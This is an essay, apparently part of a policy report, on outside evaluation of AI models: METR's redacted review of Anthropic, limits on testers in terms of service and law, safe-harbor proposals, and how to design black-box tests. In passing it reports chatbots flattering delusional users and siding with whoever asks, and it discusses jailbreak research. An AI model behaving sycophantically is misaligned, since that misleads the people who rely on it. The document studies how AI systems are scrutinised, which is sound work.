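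Amodei had promised evaluators the freedom to publish key findings. METR did publish its key findings, but without most of the evidence for them, which the promise allowed. METR also secured the useful right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures at least show readers how much they are taking on trust, though METR notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was redacted.

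Redactions are not always this damaging. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage and judged that disclosing the passages would have done the company some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment was harder because it covered the speed of Anthropic's research and the reasons for it, which are close to being trade secrets themselves.

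Access still revealed information that was missing from the public documents and that no amount of questioning a chatbot would have turned up. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not doubled the pace. In a private version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already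 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Members of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted assessment and didn't get it. In a December 4, 2026 letter to the chair of the House of Commons business committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, said the omitted information was too commercially sensitive to provide. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

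The reason Anthropic gave is better than most. Competitors would surely want to know how it speeds up its research, and people who worry about the pace of AI have reason not to want those methods to spread. But the redactions would also hide anything embarrassing, and the public has only METR's word about what was redacted. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that relying on an evaluator's word is a poor basis for safety standards. The science of how AI systems might escape human control has no settled methods of measurement yet, so an evaluator's verdict rests heavily on judgment that other researchers need to be able to examine. A short signed opinion works better in accounting, where auditors broadly agree on the rules.

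### When a government says no

A developer may withhold a model from outside testers because a government asked it to. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK's AI Security Institute typically tests new models before release, but the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the administration wanted US systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

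The administration later reversed the request, according to an October 11 *Telegraph* report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By then the models had been out for nearly three weeks, too late for testing before release. Because of the request, it would be unfair to explain the missing test solely as developers hiding a bad result. But the request doesn't show what a company would have done without it, and Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

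### The developers' case for conditions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, has published the fullest defense of letting developers decide when and how deeply outsiders assess their work. It says few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power. Some tests depend on intellectual property or infrastructure that the developer can't securely share, and detailed documents about a safeguard could help someone defeat it.

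The Forum concludes that the effort put into outside testing should depend on the risk. If a model is far from any dangerous capability, an outsider might only check the developer's own work, for instance by repeating tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. If a model is near or past a threshold, outsiders might also use their own methods. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, especially in specialized or classified fields.

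This is a good case for using qualified people and keeping some details secret, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose those people and judge how much testing a model deserves. Even if only a handful of organizations can do the work, someone other than the developer could choose among them. And if the amount of scrutiny depends on how close a model is to a threshold, others have to trust the developer's measurement of that distance. METR's review suggests that this measurement can be disputed just when it matters. The Forum itself says that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran its tests.

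### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit regular audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

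The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for new rules that lasted two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then revisited a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

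Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, when the true share was 59 percent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

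The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear now that the regulator received accurate readings.

The experiment shows that the old arrangement produced false reports and that a package of reforms greatly reduced them. It can't show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together. An AI company that paid its assessors from a pooled fund but still chose them would be trying only part of the package.

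AI also lacks some of what made the reforms work. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas researchers still argue over how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling a cheap document that the law required plants to buy. METR took no fee and has published criticism of the company that gave it access, so nothing suggests fraud on that scale in AI. An assessor who depends on a company for its next contract or invitation still has a reason to be gentle, so the effect probably runs in the same direction in AI, though its size may differ.

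The repeat measurements may carry over best to tests run through a public interface. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot ISD's election questions again and check whether the published results hold up, if the developer hasn't changed the model since. Outsiders can't check METR's redacted evidence this way.

### Separating payment from selection

Several American lawmakers want to write private assessment into law, but most of their proposals don't fix the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals for independent verification organizations. Under these plans, the state sets safety goals and licenses private bodies, which compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that such bodies understand the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster.

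The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain these organizations. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five of them, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed. Under most of these plans, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. Competition could then make verification less strict, because the verifier that asks least of its clients may attract the most.

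With a pooled fund of the kind Anthropic favors, developers would no longer pay their assessors directly. To keep developers from choosing their assessors as well, a regulator could assign them at random from a list of qualified ones, as the researchers did in Gujarat. With only a few qualified organizations, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but a developer could no longer drop an assessor that annoyed it. Assessors can also fund their own work, which METR and Anthropic have discussed for part of METR's work inside the company. The developer would then pay no fee, but it would still decide whom to invite.

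AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that approves a careless developer pays the resulting claims from its own capital, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully even if the developer is its customer. This should work reasonably well for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for the insurer to cover, but less well for a catastrophe that bankrupts the insurer or a harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

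Testers who use an ordinary account don't need these reforms, because the developer doesn't choose or pay them. They still have to accept the developer's terms of service.

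## What terms of service and the law allow an uninvited tester

A tester who breaks a developer's terms of service can lose the account or face a lawsuit. Losing the account is much more likely, because a developer can close it at once without going to court. A lawsuit is slow and expensive, and it draws attention to whatever the tester found.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. It describes no case of a developer suing a tester. The nearest thing was OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by The New York Times. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims on the ground that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

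Fear of a lawsuit can stop research even if nobody sues. More than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because its owner might sue them, according to a 2023 news report that Longpre and colleagues cite.

### What seven developers forbade in 2024

Terms of service are a contract, and they normally include a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. In early 2024, most of these companies' terms prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards). Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their policies, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

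Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most researchers. The film artist Reid Southen, working with the scientist Gary Marcus, tested the generator and found that it would produce close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It blocked credit cards and email addresses to make new accounts harder to open. It also changed its terms to threaten users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

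Such treatment affects what people choose to study. Longpre and colleagues write that testers may pick harmless topics over dangerous ones, or share findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's open-weight Llama models instead. This evidence is mostly informal and comes from the authors and their colleagues, including Southen. The authors withhold the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers involved. They also note that they didn't hear from people who were too worried to start testing, so the effect could be larger than it looks.

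### What the terms forbid now

The rules had not become much more permissive by November 2025, when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. All five prohibited platform abuse, which often included breaching safeguards and getting around bans. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms rule out research, whatever its purpose, on how easily users can break a model's safeguards. OpenAI required users to get its approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no link for requesting it. Google spread its rules across several documents, which made it hard to tell which ones applied.

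A test like ISD's election study is much safer because its questions are ordinary. The main risk is in how the tester sends them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access by script or bot unless the user has an API key or the company's permission. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit individuals from extracting output automatically, and a separate contract covers its API. ISD used an API wherever one was available, which fits rules like these. Both companies also require accurate account details, so a tester who invents a name to avoid recognition breaches their terms.

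OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids using its consumer services to build competing products, including by training AI models. A voter-information study wouldn't break these terms, but a tester who trains a small model on Claude's answers to grade other answers automatically might.

Clauses against benchmarking are a more direct obstacle. Business customers who agreed to xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) in May could not use tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" the company's services. Read literally, this banned the most ordinary kind of AI test. In October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses replaced xAI's, and its list of restrictions doesn't include the ban. (SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, now provides xAI's chatbot, Grok.) Benchmarking may still be restricted, because the new contract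 leaves most restrictions to a separate acceptable use policy that the company can update. An earlier version of xAI's policy prohibited users from circumventing safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team, a group authorized to attack the system, or had xAI's "official blessing".

Some companies let customers run benchmarks but not publish the results. The video generator Luma AI has had a clause against publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose unflattering database tests in the early 1980s led Oracle to ban publishing such results.

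Developers can also close accounts on broad grounds, so a tester could obey every rule and still lose access. OpenAI can close an account if it decides that someone's use "could cause risk or harm" to the company or anyone else, though users can appeal. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers allows the company to suspend an account on similar grounds, at its sole discretion and without notice, and to refuse a refund unless the law requires one. Users can appeal by email. Its business customers normally get at least two working days to fix a problem before a suspension, but the company can end their contracts for any reason on 30 days' notice.

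### Publishing an unwelcome result

Anthropic's terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Publishing an accurate report that Claude gives bad voting advice could harm Anthropic's reputation and so fall under this clause. There is no sign that the company has used the clause this way, and a court might well refuse to enforce it against such a report.

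The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any part of a standard-form contract that bars an individual from publishing a review, performance assessment or similar analysis of a seller's goods or services, or that penalizes the individual for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it. On its face, the Act would stop a developer from enforcing a ban on publishing benchmarks against an individual customer.

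The Act has gaps, though. It protects individuals, so it may not protect a nonprofit or a university with a business account. It covers contracts used to sell or lease goods and services, so it's unclear whether it applies to free accounts. It doesn't protect libel or the disclosure of trade secrets. And it concerns what customers may publish, so a developer can still forbid scripts and jailbreaks. Whether closing a reviewer's account counts as a forbidden penalty seems to be untested for AI products.

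An older case gives organizations some help. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without the company's consent. The state's attorney general had sued under a law against deceptive business practices. The ruling came from a state trial court and concerned the particular wording the company had used.

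The best-known recent case is *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The Center, a nonprofit, had published reports about hate speech on X. In 2023 X sued for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising, alleging that the Center had broken its terms by scraping posts and had used someone else's login to access an analysis tool. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had not sued for libel, and the judge would not let it use a contract claim to recover money it lost because advertisers believed the reports.

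This is encouraging for testers, because lost reputation is probably the largest loss a developer would suffer from an accurate test. But the judge did not rule that researchers may ignore terms of service. A developer could still sue over losses that the testing itself caused, such as the cost of answering millions of automated queries. X appealed, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Breyer also relied partly on a California law that lets judges quickly dismiss weak claims aimed at public debate, but SpaceXSI sends most disputes with American consumers to courts in Texas, under Texas law.

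### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also allows some civil lawsuits. If "authorized" meant "allowed by the terms of service", a company could make a use of its product a crime by banning it in those terms.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the researcher Christian Sandvig and colleagues planned to test whether job websites discriminated by race or sex by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. Before running the test, they challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in federal court. In March 2020 Judge John Bates concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case as moot because the researchers no longer had a prosecution to fear, and did not decide whether prosecuting them would have violated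 their freedom of speech. He also didn't rule on whether a website could sue them for breach of contract.

The Supreme Court took up the same statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate for money in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

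A chatbot customer who asks a forbidden question seems to have come through an open gate, because the developer lets customers type anything. But in a footnote the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too, and it did not address AI safeguards. Longpre and colleagues say the legal analysis of attacks that trick a model is complicated. Persuading a chatbot to reveal another customer's files looks much more like entering a closed area than persuading it to write a rude poem does.

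A tester's legal risk increases once the developer has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that continuing after the company has explicitly revoked permission can. *Van Buren* may have changed some of this reasoning. Still, a banned tester who opens another account, as Southen did, takes a larger risk than one who breaks the terms for the first time.

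Prosecution is unlikely. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and said that breaking terms of service doesn't justify charges by itself. The department can change this policy at any time. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, says the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a test for racial bias may not look for a security flaw.

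### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so researchers worried that breaking a model's safeguards might violate the law. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another to cover research on bias and other undesirable behavior in generative AI.

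The request for an exemption from Section 1201 failed in October 2024. The Copyright Office recognized the value of the research but found that the main obstacles, such as closed accounts, rate limits and terms of service, come from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have removed them. This is a fair description of the problem, but it implies that researchers need a different law. The Office did not decide that every jailbreak is legal under Section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

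### What European law adds

The European Union gives some researchers a right to data, but it was designed for social media. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Their operators must give qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public on the service. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also obtain internal data to study serious risks to society. This second route opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

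The Commission has enforced the Article at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data, and it criticized X for prohibiting scraping in its terms of service. This went further than an American court, which had refused to let X collect damages from one group of researchers.

It is less clear how much Article 40 helps someone testing a chatbot. Davidson and colleagues write that it is uncertain whether such rules cover language models. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but the duties begin only four months after the Commission designates a service. Even then, a right to public data would reveal few of a chatbot's answers, because most are private, though Grok's public replies on X may be an exception. Vetted researchers could ask for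 internal records, but they would need a regulator's approval and the company's cooperation, so this would not be an uninvited test.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, either to investigate serious risks at European level or to check that a developer complies with the Act when the documents it has supplied are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would have postponed rules for high-risk systems, but not this power.

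Article 92 therefore removes the developer's ability to refuse, but only when the Commission asks. It gives journalists and academics no right to test, though they might persuade the Commission to look into what they find.

### Safe harbors, and people who pretend to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise testers two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under Section 1201, and waives any terms that would forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize the researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any account it penalizes by mistake.

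In return, testers must report flaws promptly, avoid damaging systems, and leave other people's data alone. They may also have to keep a flaw secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a tester finds in September that a chatbot is giving voters the wrong registration deadline, the real deadline could pass before the tester is allowed to warn them. A developer also can't waive criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test.

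The obvious objection is that criminals would pose as researchers, since both may send a model the same messages.

Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal safe harbor would protect people based on their conduct rather than who they claim to be. Anyone who relied on it would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. A person who obtained instructions for a weapon and reported nothing would not be protected. This answer is persuasive, partly because the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service probably deters few serious criminals. But the safe harbor works only if someone other than the developer can judge good faith, and in 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves.

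The technical safe harbor is harder to defend, because a criminal whose account stays open may get what he wants long before anyone examines his conduct. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, nonprofits or a government research program review applicants in advance. Each organization would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse by the people it approved. Meta has let the University of Michigan play a similar role for research on its social media data. However, a developer could accept only a few friendly organizations and leave out its critics.

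One proposal is a transparent appeals process for developers that won't share control of access. The developer could still suspend a suspicious account but would have to explain why, and would restore it if the research was genuine. Impostors would gain very little from this process, but an honest tester may lose weeks, which could ruin a study timed for an election. Advance review is therefore better for planned research, and appeals are better than nothing for everyone else.

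Davidson and colleagues propose a simpler change, a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. It could also cover work that isn't adversarial, such as psychology experiments. Journalists, who don't usually have ethics committees, might not qualify.

### What developers and lawmakers had adopted by late 2026

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor, which had covered security research, to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the limits of this promise unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, lets researchers do only the minimum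 needed to prove that a vulnerability exists and asks them to coordinate with the company on when to publish.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to the proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta refused. But the promise covers evaluators the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so someone who just opens an account can't count on it.

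In the United States, neither Congress nor the Copyright Office has created a safe harbor for AI testing, so testers depend on voluntary promises from companies. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne named no adopters at the announcement. Companies that join can display a banner on their profile, which a tester can check for before starting.

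The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A toy manufacturer that adopts it could welcome tests of its talking bear's instructions and filters, but couldn't stop the company that supplies the bear's language model from enforcing its own terms.

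## How to design a test that uses only the public interface

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot a few questions and publish the worst answer, but the developer can easily dismiss it as a fluke, call the questions unfair, or point out that customers use a different version of the product. A tester has to plan for these objections before sending any questions, because the flaws behind them usually can't be fixed afterwards.

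### A claim that outputs can settle

Outputs can show what a system does, but rarely why. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer system that travel agents later used to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that agents noticed the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Anyone with a terminal could have counted how often this happened, but the screen couldn't show that the airline did it on purpose. The airline's president confirmed that when he told Congress that it built the system to favor its own flights.

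Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly conclude that black-box tests can't establish a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. But a tester can firmly attribute the evidence to the system, because the system itself gave the answers. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The tester starts from a presumption, for example that a chatbot serves two groups of users equally well, and rejects it only if the answers would be very unlikely if it were true. As in court, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption. A small or careless test will therefore tend not to overturn a presumption of safety, even if the product is unsafe.

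A test needs a specific claim, such as "This week, the free version gives Ohio residents the wrong registration deadline more than 2 percent of the time," rather than a vague one like "This chatbot is bad for voters." Bogen advises evaluators to decide what result would worry them, here an error rate above 2 percent, before they run the test. Otherwise a tester who finds a rate of 1 percent can always decide afterward that 1 percent is alarming.

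Informal exploration is a good way to find claims worth testing. But the conversation that first revealed a flaw shouldn't count when measuring how often the flaw occurs, because the tester chose that conversation for its bad answer.

### Choosing a route

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an online platform. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they saw or collect records of it. A scraping audit sends repeated automated queries, a sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit recruits people to do what those programs do. These designs were intended for search engines and social networks, but they also suit chatbots. Only the code audit normally needs the developer's help, and even with the code, researchers may not be able to tell what it does. After Reddit published part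 of the code that ranks its posts, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that code did.

An API test is similar to a scraping audit. It costs little, a script can send thousands of questions, and the tester can usually request a model by name. The test can show how the model might behave in another company's product, but only if the tester knows that company's instructions and settings. It is a poor guide to how the developer's own app behaves.

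Testing the consumer app shows what customers on a particular plan receive, but it is slow, and many terms of service forbid automating it. In 2026 a Stanford team that automated it limited itself to 150 questions every three hours and cut six standard tests from 28,659 questions to 858 to make the work manageable.

A tester who buys a device such as a talking bear can examine the whole product, including the manufacturer's instructions and filters. Speech complicates the test, because the bear may give a bad answer after mishearing the question. The tester can play the same recording of a child's voice each time to keep the input constant, and record the replies. It's worth buying several bears from different shops, in case they run different software.

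Testers can use simulated accounts to check whether a product treats people differently according to their age, location or past conversations. These accounts are also useful on sensitive subjects, because nobody has to disclose a real illness or debt. But they may breach terms that require accurate account details, and the product may not treat an account with a week of invented history like one used for two years. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of the five designs, partly because real people using a website are less likely to break the law or its terms than programs doing the same thing.

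Data donated by users shows what people really ask and what answers they get. However, the donors may not be typical users, and the conversations they least want to share, such as those about health or money, are often the ones a tester most needs. Because the tester doesn't control the questions, it's also hard to tell what caused a bad answer. Asking users to describe their conversations from memory is even worse, since Sandvig and colleagues mention surveys in which up to half of people's reports about their own behavior were wrong. Donated conversations may be most useful as a source of realistic questions for tests that use another method.

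### How an API differs from the app

An app usually includes the developer's system prompt and filters, and it may also use memories of earlier conversations and search the web. Through an API, the tester normally writes the system prompt or leaves it out, and the model has no memory or search unless the tester supplies them. Some filters may still apply. For example, if a voter asks for a registration deadline, the app might look it up on an official website, while the same model through the API might give last year's date from its training data.

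The Stanford study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website from March to May 2026, using identical questions from nine standard tests. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

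Some gaps were much larger. One test presented moral disputes from an online forum in two versions, with the blame reversed, to see whether a model would side with whoever was asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the asker's side in both versions 27 percent of the time through the API and 56 percent of the time on the website. Rankings also changed on a test of common-sense reasoning, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API but scored slightly below it on the website.

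Wang and colleagues had turned off memory and, where they could, web search, so those features probably don't explain much of the gap. They also tried adding publicly circulated copies of the developers' system prompts, but the average gap, ignoring which route scored higher, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings didn't significantly affect accuracy. The copied prompts may have been incomplete, and the website may have been running a slightly different model, which the researchers couldn't check. But testers apparently can't make the API a reliable substitute for the app using only what the developer makes public.

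Testers can't correct for the difference between the API and the app by subtracting a fixed amount from the API score. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in both directions, using 56 long conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o behaved badly, for instance by flattering the user or encouraging the delusion, almost twice as much through the API as in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. OpenAI's documentation described both API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models.

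*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how readily chatbots endorse pseudoscience, also found gaps in both directions. On its scale, where higher scores mean more endorsement, GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven newer models and found that their answers were less hostile through the API.

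The safest course is to test the product the claim is about. If that would take too long, a tester can run the full test through the API and a random sample of it through the app, then report both results.

### Drawing the questions

A failure rate applies to a particular set of uses, so the tester has to define that set. For a voting test, the set might be all the questions that Ohio residents asked an election hotline in the past year, and the tester would draw questions at random from the hotline's log. If the tester invents the questions, the result applies only to those questions, and readers have to judge how much they resemble real ones.

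A tester can include extra examples of a rare but dangerous use if the analysis corrects for them. Suppose emergencies make up 10 percent of the calls to a medical helpline but half of the test questions. If the chatbot fails on 8 percent of emergencies and 2 percent of everything else, the raw failure rate is 5 percent, but the rate for the helpline's real mix of calls is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.6 percent. The tester should also keep the questions private until the test is over, because the developer might prepare for them.

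### Pairs and other controls

If a chatbot gives a woman poor advice about chest pain, it might have given a man the same advice. A tester can find out by asking the same question twice, changing only the patient's sex. Social scientists have long tested employers this way, sending out equally good résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. If the résumés with names like Emily get more replies on average, the names are the likely reason.

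Everything else about the two questions should stay the same. Wang and colleagues held each question back until the API and all the browser windows were ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds, so that an update couldn't affect only one side. A tester working by hand can ask both versions in the same hour, in random order. Some changes alter more than the tester intends. A name can suggest age or class as well as race, for example, so it helps to use several names for each group.

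Pairing also makes a test more precise. Some questions are harder than others in every version, and comparing the two answers to each question removes much of this variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing two models, which works equally well for two wordings. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference between them.

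It's also wise to run the method on a case where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no real difference. If a test finds one, the test is faulty. To check whether the test misses real problems, a tester can plant bad answers and see whether the graders catch them.

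### What repeated questions are worth

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so asking only once may miss a failure that happens one time in three. But a tester learns much less from five answers to one question than from one answer to each of five questions. If the model has learned the wrong deadline for Ohio, it will probably repeat it all five times.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the repeated answers are. It is 0 if one answer's failure tells nothing about the other answers to the same prompt, and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. Suppose a single result has variance σ². The average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. With correlated results, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², so the variance of the average is

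[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The factor in the last brackets is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to calculate how many students a trial needs when students in the same seminar resemble each other.

If a tester runs 200 prompts five times each and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4. The 1,000 answers are then equivalent to 1,000 / 3.4, or about 294, independent trials. Running each prompt once would have been equivalent to 200 trials, and running each twice to 250. However many times the tester repeats the same 200 prompts, the equivalent number of trials cannot exceed 200 / 0.6, or about 333, whereas 1,000 different prompts run once each would give 1,000.

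Treating related trials as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. If 10 percent of the answers fail, a tester who counts 1,000 independent trials will report a margin of error of 1.9 points either way, when the correct margin is about 3.4. Miller examined a mathematics test made of 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the translations as 2,500 separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the resemblance between translations gave 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

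The remedy is simple. The tester averages the repeats for each prompt and then treats the prompts, rather than the answers, as the data. (If several prompts are rewordings of one question, they belong together as well.)

Temperature is an API setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce the variation, unless the low temperature is itself the subject of the test. For example, a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions might range evenly from one-third to certainty, for an average of 67 percent. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question above 50 percent right and every question below 50 percent wrong. The same model then scores 75 percent.

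### What it means to find no failures

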